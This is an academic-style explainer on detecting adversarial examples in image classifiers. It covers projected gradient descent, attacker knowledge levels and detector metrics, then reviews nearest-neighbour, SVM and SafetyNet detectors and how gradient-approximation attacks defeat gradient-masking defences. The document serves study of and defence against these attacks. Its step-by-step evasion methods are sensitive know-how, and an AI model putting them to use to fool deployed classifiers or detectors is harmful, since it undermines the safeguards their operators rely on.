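# Building an adversarial-example detector into a neural network classifier

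## Adversarial examples, detectors and the wish for an all-neural defence

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated bound, so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. The change to an image can be too small for a person to notice, yet make the classifier label a cat as a dog, sometimes with near certainty. Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on neural networks in 2013 and 2014. Some researchers have since tried to train classifiers that give the right label despite the change. Others add a detector, a component that decides whether to reject an input instead of classifying it.

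Many detectors are only partly neural. They take numbers from inside the classifier and pass them to a non-neural method, such as a nearest-neighbour search or a support vector machine. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, Katzir and Elovici (2018) built a detector that looks up an image's nearest neighbours at every layer of the classifier. They listed the non-neural part among its limitations and would have preferred a detector inside the classifier itself. The problem is still open, and detectors with separate components continue to appear. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) uses nearest-neighbour distances, and *FeatureLens* (2025) describes a detector that passes 51 measurements of an image to a shallow classifier, such as a support vector machine.

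### What a neural classifier computes

To a computer an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural classifier passes this list through a series of layers. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, layer i computes

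Fⁱ(x) = ReLU(Aⁱ · Fⁱ⁻¹(x) + bⁱ)

where Aⁱ is a matrix of weights, bⁱ is a vector, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers that leave a layer are its activations. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit Z, and the class with the largest logit is the classifier's answer. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1: the probability of class i is exp(Zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(Zⱼ) over all classes j.

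Training measures error with a loss L(θ, x, y), where θ is all the weights, x is the input and y is the true label. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ shows how fast the loss rises as each weight rises, and training takes many small steps in the opposite direction. The same calculation, carried back one stage further, gives the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which shows how fast the loss rises as each value in the image rises. An attacker uses this gradient to change the image and leaves the weights alone.

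### Projected gradient descent

The attacker's changes to an image must be limited, because otherwise the attacker could simply replace a cat with a dog. The perturbation bound ε is the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squares, so it allows a large change at a few pixels if the rest change little. A common bound for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L∞, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

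Projected gradient descent is the standard way to search within the bound. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with its sign, +1 or −1. The projection Π brings the result back into the allowed region. For an L∞ bound, it clips each value to within ε of the original. The word "descent" is a little misleading, because the attack increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

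In this example, an image has two pixels, x = (0.60, 0.50), and a one-layer classifier has logits 5x₁ for cat and 5x₂ for dog. The logits are 3.0 and 2.5, so softmax gives cat a probability of 0.62. The true label is cat, and the gradient of the loss is (−1.89, +1.89), so darkening the first pixel or brightening the second raises the loss. ε is 0.07 in L∞, and α is 0.04.

- After one step the image is (0.56, 0.54), and cat still wins with 0.52.
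- The next step leads to (0.52, 0.58), which breaks the bound at both pixels. The projection moves the image back to (0.53, 0.57). The logits are now 2.65 and 2.85, the probability of cat is 0.45, and the classifier answers dog.

The change has an L∞ size of 0.07 and an L2 size of about 0.10. Real attacks can make much smaller changes to each value because an image has so many values to change. In a linear classifier like this one, the attacker can shift the gap between two logits by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, that is 0.07 × 10 = 0.7, which is more than the gap of 0.5. With 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, absolute weights averaging about 0.005 would close the same gap. Deep networks are not linear, so the attack recomputes the gradient at every step.

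The attack above is untargeted because any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label t in advance and takes steps that reduce the loss for t instead of increasing the loss for y. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which Katzir and Elovici used to test their detector, is targeted. It searches for the smallest change that produces t, rather than fixing a bound on the change in advance. It does this by minimising the squared L2 distance plus a constant times a term that falls as the logit of t increases relative to the other logits.

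To test how well projected gradient descent finds adversarial examples, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses lay close together, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Even so, the search can miss adversarial examples, so failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

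### Three attackers

A detector's results mean little without knowing what the attacker knew. The weakest attacker, which Carlini and Wagner call the zero-knowledge adversary, is unaware of the detector and attacks only the classifier. They argue that any useful detector should catch these attacks. Their strongest attacker, the perfect-knowledge adversary, knows every parameter of both the classifier and the detector and can compute gradients through both, where gradients exist.

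An attacker with only query access falls in between. This attacker can submit images and see the outputs but cannot see the weights, which is how *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attack. The attacker can still estimate a slope by nudging an input and comparing the outputs, but this takes many queries. Carlini and Wagner's middle case is instead a limited-knowledge adversary, who knows the design and training method of the defence. This adversary trains a substitute copy, attacks it, and expects the resulting images to fool the original too.

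A detector-aware attack searches for an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. This is easiest for an attacker who has full knowledge of the classifier and detector, but one who can only query the system can also try it if the system reveals when it rejects an input.

### How to score a detector

Most detectors compute a score for each input and reject the input if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it rejects. Moving the threshold to reject more adversarial examples generally rejects more clean inputs too. To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly drawn adversarial example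 scores higher than a randomly drawn clean input, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. The bypass rate is the share of successful attacks on the classifier that the detector accepts, at a fixed false-positive rate.

Robust accuracy with rejection judges the classifier and detector as one system. Tramèr (2021) defines it formally, as an error rate, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. A system f is robust on an image x with label y if f(x) = y and if, for every x′ within distance ε of x, f(x′) is either y or "reject". Robust accuracy with rejection is the share of images for which this holds. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a system cannot score well by rejecting everything. The definition is lenient in that it does not penalise rejecting a harmless image with a little noise in it. Because the definition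 covers every x′ within distance ε, testing with any particular attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy with rejection.

An example with 100 images shows how AUC differs from this measure. Suppose the classifier labels all 100 clean images correctly, and an unaware attacker makes one adversarial example from each. Detectors A and B give identical scores to these 200 inputs but differ on inputs the attacker never tried.

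| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images rejected | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Unaware attacks rejected | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| AUC against the unaware attacker | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Images with some adversarial example within ε that the detector accepts | 5 | 100 |
| Bypass rate of the best detector-aware attack | 5% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy with rejection | 90% | 0% |

Detector A fails on the five clean images it rejects and on five others where an attack succeeds, whereas detector B fails on every image. There are usually many adversarial examples around each image, but the AUC is computed from only one of them, chosen by someone who was not trying to evade the detector, so it does not distinguish A from B.

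Published detectors have often turned out to resemble B. For example, Grosse and colleagues gave a digit classifier an eleventh class reserved for adversarial examples. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this detector, it caught 98.5% of attacks by an attacker who didn't know about it. They then attacked the defended network directly and succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average than those needed to fool the undefended network.

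Newer work shows the same drop, though not always as steep. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.989 on CIFAR-10 against projected gradient descent by an attacker unaware of the detector, and 0.824 when the attack took the detector into account, though the two figures come from separate protocols. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four older kinds of detector directly, each through its own score. On CIFAR-10 the AUC fell to between 0.005 and 0.03, and the bypass rate was 98% or more. An AUC that far below 0.5 means that the detector rated adversarial examples as cleaner than real clean images. Their proposed detector, a second neural network called a verifier, kept an AUC of 0.79, but 57% of successful attacks still passed it. Those figures are for L∞ attacks. Against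 an L2 attack on the same data, the bypass rate was about 96%, so a result for one norm can't be assumed to hold for another.

Katzir and Elovici's detector had an AUC on CIFAR-10 of 0.92 over all test images and 0.95 over those the classifier labels correctly when clean. Both figures are for an attacker who does not know about the detector.

### What "all-neural" can mean

Katzir and Elovici write in their limitations section that they would ideally like "an all DNN solution making the detector an integral part of the classifier", where DNN stands for deep neural network. They return to the idea under future work, where they have the different hope of narrowing the gap between human perception and neural classification, and they leave the details open. The solution they wish for combines three properties that a system can have separately.

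An all-neural defence can have three properties. The first is a differentiable detector score, which has a usable gradient with respect to the input and the detector's parameters. A vote among nearest neighbours has no usable gradient because it changes in jumps and is flat in between. The second is joint training, in which the classifier and detector learn under one loss, so the detector's mistakes also change the classifier's weights. The third is that the classifier and detector form one network, with the detector as extra layers or an extra output. An extra output class that means "reject this input" is called an abstain class. A detector that is part of the classifier network and trains with it is called an integrated detector.

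A detector can be differentiable without being trained jointly with the classifier or forming a single network with it. Metzen and colleagues, in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), first train a classifier, then freeze its weights and train a small network that branches off at one of its layers and estimates the probability that the input is adversarial. Gradients can pass through both, but the two are not trained jointly, and it is debatable whether they form a single network. The verifier in *Learning to Verify* is more clearly separate, since it starts as a copy of the classifier and then runs beside it as a second complete network, while the classifier stays fixed. *FADER* (2020) likewise attaches an end-to-end differentiable detector to a network that has already been trained. Two separate networks can also be trained jointly, using one loss.

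Grosse and colleagues' eleventh class, by contrast, has all three properties, yet every attack by an informed adversary defeated it, so an all-neural design does not by itself make a defence robust.

An all-neural defence is attractive because it makes the detector easier to train against attacks. *GAT* (2019) warns that a naively trained detector can lose much of its accuracy when the attacker targets it as well as the classifier, and includes the attack in the detector's training objective. This requires repeatedly finding inputs that fool the current detector, which is far easier with gradients. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed this kind of training from their verifier, its AUC under attack on CIFAR-10 dropped from 0.82 to 0.01. Training the classifier jointly with the detector could also shift the classifier's activations in ways that make both its labels more reliable and attacks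 easier to detect.

But the attacker can follow the same gradients. Katzir and Elovici point out that an adversary can treat a classifier and a differentiable defence as a single unit and compute a change that fools both. They therefore called blocking the gradient mandatory for any defence, though not sufficient, and chose nearest neighbours partly to meet that requirement. Their wish for an all-neural detector is hard to reconcile with it, because such a detector would not block the gradient as the nearest-neighbour search was meant to.

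## How a detector with a non-neural part works, and what it costs

Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a cat so that a classifier labels it "dog". The picture still looks like a cat, so its activations in the first layers should resemble those of other cats. In the last layer, they must resemble those of dogs for the classifier to give that label, so they switch from one class to the other somewhere in between. The activations of clean images can switch too, but mostly in the early layers, before the network has separated the classes. Katzir and Elovici built their detector to flag unusually late switches.

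### From activations to a score

The detector starts from a set of clean, labelled images that the classifier did not train on. Each image goes through the classifier, and the detector records the activations of every layer, counting the input as layer 0. A layer can have a very large number of activations, so Katzir and Elovici reduce them with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the recorded activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary next most, and so on. For each layer, an image's positions along the first 100 directions replace its original activations. Layers with fewer than 100 outputs keep all their dimensions. Katzir and Elovici chose 100 by trial and error, and report that this number affects the detector's accuracy.

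Each layer then gets its own k-nearest-neighbour classifier. To label a new image, the classifier finds the five stored images whose shortened activations at that layer are closest to the new image's, and takes their most common label. Using a number other than five made little difference. Each image thus gets a sequence of labels, one per layer, such as "dog, cat, cat, cat, cat".

The detector also needs to know how often clean images change label. For each layer i, the switch probability pᵢ is the share of clean images whose label at layer i differs from their label at layer i − 1. A new image's score is then the log-likelihood of its pattern of switches:

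score = Σᵢ log(pᵢ) over the layers where the label switches + Σᵢ log(1 − pᵢ) over the layers where it stays the same

This formula treats the switches as independent. They probably aren't, since an image near the border between two classes at one layer is likely to be near it at the next. But the detector only uses the score to rank inputs, so the score doesn't need to be a true probability.

The following invented example has an input and four layers, so there are four places where the label can switch.

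| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch probability | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | | |
| Clean: dog, cat, cat, cat, cat | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.282 | −1.26 |
| Adversarial: cat, cat, cat, cat, dog | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.009 | −4.75 |
| Clean but ambiguous: cat, dog, dog, cat, cat | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.031 | −3.46 |

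The clean image and the adversarial example both switch once. A switch at the first step contributes −0.92 to the score and a switch at the last step contributes −3.91, which accounts for most of the gap between their scores. With a cutoff of −3, the detector would reject the adversarial example but also the ambiguous clean image.

To set the cutoff, Katzir and Elovici attack a further set of images with Carlini and Wagner's method, then choose the value that catches the most adversarial examples while keeping the false-positive rate under a chosen limit. They model normal behaviour with switch probabilities taken from clean images only, because they wanted the detector to work against attacks that nobody had invented yet. The cutoff could also be set from clean images alone. Raising it never catches fewer adversarial examples, so the best choice is the highest cutoff that respects the limit,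 and that depends only on the clean images' scores.

### How well it worked

Katzir and Elovici tested the detector on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their MNIST classifier has six layers and an accuracy of 99.1%. They used half of the 10,000 test images to build the detector and attacked the other half. The CIFAR-10 classifier has 34 layers and an accuracy of 93.6%. They picked a wrong class at random as the target for each image, and the attack succeeded every time on both collections.

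The detector's AUC was 0.91 on MNIST and 0.92 on all the CIFAR-10 test images. Katzir and Elovici report 0.97 for CIFAR-10 in the 2019 conference version.

On CIFAR-10, the adversarial examples switched labels more often than clean images through most of the network, so the detector could use more than one late switch. The score also had almost no correlation with the size of the change to the image (0.009). Katzir and Elovici took this as evidence that the detector responds to something inherent in adversarial examples, which future attacks would share. This is a weak argument, because all the examples came from one attack, which targeted only the classifier and didn't optimize for a normal pattern of switches. The score depends on where the label switches, not on which classes are involved, so an image whose neighbours belong to the wrong class from the start would score like a clean one.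 The attack didn't search for such images, so the results don't show how rare they are.

### Layer detectors, a combiner and a final rule

Other detectors replace the nearest-neighbour search or the log-likelihood with something else but have much the same structure. *FADER* describes this structure in three parts. A layer detector φᵢ turns the activations zᵢ of one layer into a score for each class, which should be high if the image looks like a natural member of that class. A combiner σ merges the scores from the chosen layers into a single list o, again with one score per class. The final rule adds a fixed threshold θ to the list as the score for "reject" and picks the largest entry:

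sᵢ = φᵢ(zᵢ),  o = σ(s₁, …, sₖ),  answer = largest entry of [o + α·y ; θ]

Here y is the classifier's own output, and α sets how much it counts. A detector that reads a single layer needs no combiner.

Kernel density estimation is one of the simplest layer detectors. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, apply it to the last hidden layer. If the classifier labels an image as class t, the detector adds up a contribution from every training image of that class:

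K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / h²)

where z and zᵢ are the activations of the new image and of training image i, and h is a bandwidth. With h = 1, a training image at distance 1 contributes 0.37 and one at distance 3 contributes only 0.0001. A low total means that few training images of class t lie nearby. Too small a bandwidth makes the estimate spiky, with gaps between training images, and too large a bandwidth smooths away the shape of the class.

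Feinman and colleagues combine the density with a measure of how much the classifier's outputs vary over 50 runs on the same image, each with randomly chosen neurons switched off. Logistic regression, a simple formula, weighs the two numbers and returns the probability that the image is adversarial. They fit its weights on clean images and adversarial examples from four kinds of attack. The combined detector had an AUC of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10, with randomly perturbed images counted as harmless.

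The two measurements fail on different attacks. One attack on CIFAR-10 kept altering the image long after the classifier began misclassifying it. The adversarial image had a lower density than the original in 98.8% of cases but a higher variation in only 4.0%, presumably because the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer had become very high.

Neural Reject, which comes from *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017), uses a support vector machine (SVM) instead. For each class, the SVM computes

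score(z) = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / γ) + b

The sum runs over the support vectors, the training examples that the SVM keeps as reference points, and the weights wᵢ can be positive or negative. Far from every support vector, all the exponentials are close to zero, so no class gets a high score and the system rejects the input. The experiments used the vision system of a humanoid robot, iCub, in which a pre-trained network already supplied features to an SVM. Under attack, an SVM of this kind without the rejection rule lost accuracy about as quickly as a linear SVM. Adding the rule slowed the loss in most cases. With larger changes, however, the attacked images moved into the region of another class, where the rule could no longer detect them by their distance from the training data.

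Because of that weakness, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) used several layers in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*. Deep Neural Rejection puts an SVM on each of three layers, and a fourth SVM combines their outputs. The combiner has to be trained on the layer SVMs' outputs for images they were not trained on, or it would rely on them too much. Sotgiu and colleagues therefore split the data into three parts, train the layer SVMs on two, record their outputs on the third, and repeat this until each part has been held out once. The system rejects an input if the combiner's highest class score does not exceed the threshold.

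Papernot and McDaniel's *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) is the closest design to Katzir and Elovici's. It also searches for neighbours at every layer, but it takes 75 at each layer and pools all their labels. The nonconformity of a possible label j is the number of these neighbours with a different label. The p-value of j is the share of images in a calibration set of a few hundred held-out labelled images whose true labels have an equal or higher nonconformity. The label with the highest p-value becomes the answer, and that p-value is the answer's credibility.

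For example, a network with four layers gives 300 neighbours. If 280 of them are cats, the label "cat" has a nonconformity of 20. If 450 of 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of at least 20, the credibility is 0.6. An adversarial example might have 160 dogs and 140 cats among its neighbours, because the early layers still place it with the cats. The predicted label is then "dog", with a nonconformity of 140. If only 15 calibration images have a nonconformity at least that high, the credibility is 0.02. On traffic-sign images, Papernot and McDaniel found that most adversarial examples had a credibility below 0.5. In two of the three attacks, the unprotected network often gave its wrong answers a probability above 0.9.

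Pooling the neighbours discards the order of the layers, which Katzir and Elovici's score uses. But their method reduces five neighbours to one label, so it loses the difference between a three-to-two vote and a unanimous one. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) keeps more of this information by counting the neighbours from each class at each layer. It then tests whether these counts fit the usual distribution for clean images with the same predicted label.

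| Detector | Layers read | Layer detector | Combiner | Source of the final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | last hidden layer | density around the predicted class | none for the density alone | classifier |
| Neural Reject | last hidden layer | SVM | none | SVM |
| Deep Neural Rejection | three | one SVM per layer | SVM | combiner |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbours | every layer | 75 nearest neighbours | comparison with a calibration set | neighbours |
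| Katzir and Elovici | every layer | PCA and 5 nearest neighbours | log-likelihood of switches | classifier |

The last column differs slightly from *FADER*, which sets α to zero for all the detectors it reviews, meaning that the classifier's output does not affect the final label. That is correct for the SVM methods and Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, but kernel density estimation needs the classifier's label first and only decides whether to accept it.

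### Storage and search

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, lists detection rate, false-positive rate, training time, extra parameters and response time among the criteria for judging a detector. Detectors that compare each input with stored examples tend to need a lot of extra memory and respond slowly.

Deep k-Nearest Neighbours stores the output of every layer for every training image. The first layers of Papernot and McDaniel's networks have tens of thousands of activations. At 20,000 activations, storing one layer's output for the 60,000 MNIST training images would take 1.2 billion numbers. Katzir and Elovici greatly reduce this with PCA, but the total still grows with the depth of the network. If their CIFAR-10 detector stored 5,000 images, as their MNIST one did, 34 layers with 100 numbers each would take about 17 million numbers, compared with about 15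 million parameters in the classifier. PCA also needs a table of 100 weights for every activation, or 2 million numbers for a layer of 20,000. Katzir and Elovici describe the extra computation as marginal but warn that the memory could become significant in modern, deeper networks.

A plain nearest-neighbour search compares a new image with every stored one, at every layer. Papernot and McDaniel speed this up with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into groups so that similar vectors tend to land in the same group. The search then covers only the images that share a group with the new one, so it can miss some true neighbours.

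An SVM keeps only its support vectors, but there can be many, and the designer can't set the number in advance. The system has to compute a distance to each of these reference points whenever it classifies an image. *FADER* counted 25,555 reference points in Deep Neural Rejection on CIFAR-10. The SVMs on its three layers held 7,198, 3,100 and 5,257, and the combiner held the other 10,000. The training set for these SVMs also had 10,000 images, so the combiner appears to have kept every training example. Neural Reject, which reads one layer, needed about 5,000 reference points.

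These detectors also take training data away from the classifier. Sotgiu and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier on 40,000 of the 50,000 training images, and trained the detector on images the classifier had not trained on. A network can fit its training images unusually well, so a detector that learned only from those might mistake ordinary new images for strange ones. Where labelled images are scarce, setting some aside for the detector could make the classifier worse.

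### Parts that never learn from the detector's mistakes

Each part of Katzir and Elovici's detector is fitted for its own purpose. PCA keeps the directions in which activations vary most, the nearest-neighbour classifiers predict labels, and the switch probabilities are simple counts. For Deep Neural Rejection, Sotgiu and colleagues similarly train the SVMs to predict the correct class, choose their settings for accuracy on clean images, and set the threshold last. When the finished system accepts an adversarial example, that mistake is not used to adjust the earlier parts. *FADER* identifies this separate tuning as a general weakness of detectors that read several layers.

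Choosing the combiner separately can even make a detector worse than its parts. In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) scored the activations of a trained network using a distance from the average of each class (the Mahalanobis distance), an estimate of how many dimensions the data fill around an input (local intrinsic dimensionality), and an SVM that draws a boundary around clean data. They combined the scores with logistic regression. When the regression was trained on the same type of attack used in testing, the combination had the best AUC in 22 of 24 settings, including one tie.

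Craighero and colleagues then tuned the whole detector on the fast gradient sign method and tested it on other attacks. The worst of the 18 settings was CIFAR-100 images under an attack that repeats the fast gradient sign step, where the combined AUC was 0.60. Two of the three components scored 0.98 and 0.96 alone. The third, local intrinsic dimensionality, fell to 0.31, and the weights learned from the earlier attack gave it enough influence to lower the combined score. When tuned on the same attack used in the test, the combination reached 0.99. The loss was much smaller in most other settings, but the useful layers and the best weights both depended on the attack, which a defender can't know beforehand. None of these tests involved an attacker trying to evade the detector.

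Tuning the added parts better does not change the classifier's activations. The classifier is trained to separate cats from dogs, but nothing in that training keeps the activations of an altered cat image apart from those of a real dog, so the detector depends on whatever differences happen to remain. Sotgiu and colleagues argue that even small changes can make adversarial examples indistinguishable from the target class at the last layer. Papernot and McDaniel found more signs of them in earlier layers, where the neighbours of adversarial examples had a wider mix of labels than those of clean images. PCA may remove some of these signs, because it keeps the directions in which clean images vary most, and adversarial examples may stand out in others.

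### False alarms

Katzir and Elovici's classifier mislabels 6.3% of all clean CIFAR-10 images, but between 30% and 40% of the clean images that the detector rejects. Misclassified images often switch labels between layers, including among the last ten, so they look much like adversarial examples to the detector.

Whether it is a fault to reject a clean image that the classifier mislabels depends on the detector's purpose. The rejection is a false alarm for someone who wants to know whether an attack is under way, but it may help someone who wants to avoid wrong answers. It doesn't lower robust accuracy with rejection, because an image that the classifier mislabels when clean already counts as an error. For example, suppose a classifier mislabels 63 of 1,000 clean images, and a detector with a 10% false-positive rate rejects 100 of the 1,000, including 35 of the mislabeled ones. The detector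 has then stopped more than half of the classifier's mistakes, but it has also rejected 65 images that the classifier labeled correctly.

Katzir and Elovici left out the images that the classifier mislabelled when they computed their CIFAR-10 AUC of 0.95. This is a fair way to measure how well the detector separates attacks from images that the classifier labels correctly. In use, however, nobody knows which images are mislabelled, so the AUC for the whole test set, 0.92, is closer to what an operator would see.

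False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, a detector with a false-positive rate of 10% rejects 999 clean inputs to catch at most 10 attacks. Sotgiu and colleagues set their threshold to give this 10% rate. Lowering the rate usually means missing more attacks, especially those that make small changes. *HAWKEYE* (Koo, Roth and Bagchi, 2019) examined Feature Squeezing, a detector that compares the classifier's outputs for an image and a simplified copy, and rejects the image if they differ by more than a threshold. One threshold caught 91% of attacks that changed pixels by 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. The same threshold caught only 58% of attacks that changed pixels by 2. Lowering it to catch 90% of these raised the false-positive rate to 17.9%.

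### The case for a separate component

A separate detector can protect an existing classifier. Koo and colleagues point out that many developers start from a network someone else has trained, because training one from scratch is difficult, and so prefer a defence that doesn't modify it. Deep k-Nearest Neighbours works with a network trained by any standard method. It needs access to the network's inner layers and training data, but it doesn't change the weights.

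In Papernot and McDaniel's tests, replacing the network's answers with those of the neighbours also barely changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on photographs of house numbers, and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs. These figures count every answer, however low its credibility. If the system rejects some inputs, its accuracy on clean images can fall even though the classifier is unchanged. Sotgiu and colleagues count rejected clean images as errors, so a threshold that rejects 10% of them limits this accuracy to 90%.

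Training can also take less computation. Deep Neural Rejection needs no adversarial examples, whereas training a classifier to resist attacks means generating new ones throughout. After training, the operator can still change the balance between missed attacks and false alarms by moving a threshold. For the iCub robot, a stricter threshold could further improve security without retraining the deep network.

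Most of these advantages come from keeping the detector separate and would remain if it were neural. *HAWKEYE*, for example, is a small four-layer neural network that reads the output of an unmodified classifier. Nearest neighbours also have an advantage of their own, because they can be used to explain a decision. Papernot and McDaniel's method can show a user the training images that support an answer, and the user can see whether those images resemble the input. Katzir and Elovici claimed another advantage for nearest neighbours, that an attacker can't follow gradients through the search.

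## Whether blocking gradients protects a detector

Katzir and Elovici considered blocking the gradient necessary but not sufficient. They thought that any defence with a direct gradient was easy to overcome, but knew that attackers had already beaten other defences that had no usable gradients. They expected the nearest-neighbour vote to stop "all simple, gradient based attacks" on their detector.

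### SafetyNet

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, had already built a detector on the same idea and placed more confidence in it. SafetyNet compares each activation in a late layer with a threshold to produce a code of zeros and ones. (A finer version uses several thresholds.) A support vector machine like the one in Neural Reject then compares this code, c, with stored codes cᵢ from clean images and adversarial examples. Each stored code adds a learned weight times exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) to the output, where σ sets how close c must be to cᵢ for cᵢ to have an effect.

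Both steps obstruct the gradient. A threshold's output doesn't change when an activation moves a little, so its slope is zero except at the threshold, where the output jumps. The exponential has a slope, but when σ is small, it is tiny unless c is very close to a stored code. Suppose c and a stored code are both binary and differ in 40 places, so their squared distance is 40. The stored code contributes exp(−20), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, with σ = 1, and 0.45 with σ = 5.

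Lu and colleagues ran attacks aimed at the classifier and the detector together. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on a differentiable detector network of the kind Metzen and colleagues proposed. The table gives the percentage of attacked CIFAR-10 images that the classifier got wrong and the detector accepted.

| Attack | SafetyNet | Differentiable detector |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (changes few values) | 19.7 | 20.7 |
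| L2 | 18.7 | 12.3 |
| Fast gradient sign | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepFool (heads for the nearest class boundary) | 22.0 | 96.2 |

SafetyNet did far better against DeepFool, but the differentiable detector did better against two of the other three attacks. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, SafetyNet did better against all five attacks. Against the L2 attack, its figure was 26%, compared with 36% for the differentiable detector (lower is better). The low figures for the differentiable detector suggest that some of these attacks were weak. Katzir and Elovici note that Carlini and Wagner fooled a detector of that kind and its classifier at the same time.

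To simulate an attacker with full access, Lu and colleagues replaced the detector's thresholds with a smooth curve and increased σ. The attacks still tended to fail, probably because a copy smooth enough to search was too different from the real detector. Their conclusion that the search is intractable in principle is too strong. They based it on the search not being convex, since the images that produce a required code can form several disconnected regions. But attacking an ordinary neural network isn't a convex problem either, and projected gradient descent does it routinely. Lu and colleagues themselves wanted a better design whose discrete problem "does not naturally admit smoothing".

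### Three ways to obscure a gradient

Gradient masking is a defence's lack of useful gradients, which makes gradient attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes this happen, and called the effect obfuscated gradients. They found three forms of it:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step such as rounding, or because its arithmetic is unstable.
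- Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices for each input. A gradient computed for one random choice can be misleading for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long calculations, for example when a defence runs an image through a network many times. Multiplying many derivatives together can give a number too small or too large to use.

A nearest-neighbour vote and SafetyNet's thresholds both shatter gradients. Replacing the thresholds with a smooth approximation would recover a gradient, but SafetyNet's narrow exponentials would shrink it.

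Attackers use a different method against each form of gradient blocking. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random choices. If the defence uses a long calculation, the attacker can sometimes rewrite the problem so that the gradient avoids the calculation. For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, which replaces the step that shatters the gradient with a smooth approximation, but only when computing the gradient.

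### How a stand-in restores the attack

Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass computes the output for the current image, and the backward pass calculates how that output would change with each pixel. To attack a defence that has a step without a gradient, the attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but uses the gradient of a similar smooth function for that step on the backward pass.

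Suppose a detector accepts an image only if a certain activation is above 0.5, and the activation is now 0.42. The threshold's true slope is zero there, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The attacker instead pretends that the slope is 1, as if the threshold passed its input through unchanged, and raises the activation by 0.04 at a time. After three steps the activation is 0.54, and the real detector accepts the image. The attack works even though the pretended slope is wrong at every step, because it only needs the slope's sign to give the right direction.

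The attack has to use the real defence in the forward pass because otherwise it could find an image that fools only the stand-in. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

Thermometer encoding, one of their cases, works much like SafetyNet's codes but acts on the pixels. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Its designers attacked it with a method built for such codes and measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 within an L∞ bound of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump in the encoding with a ramp in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%.

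"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, but none proved it mathematically. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially.

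| Defence | How it works | Gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns pixel values into codes | shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | compress, crop or rebuild the image | shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | measures distances to nearest neighbours | shattered | 5% |
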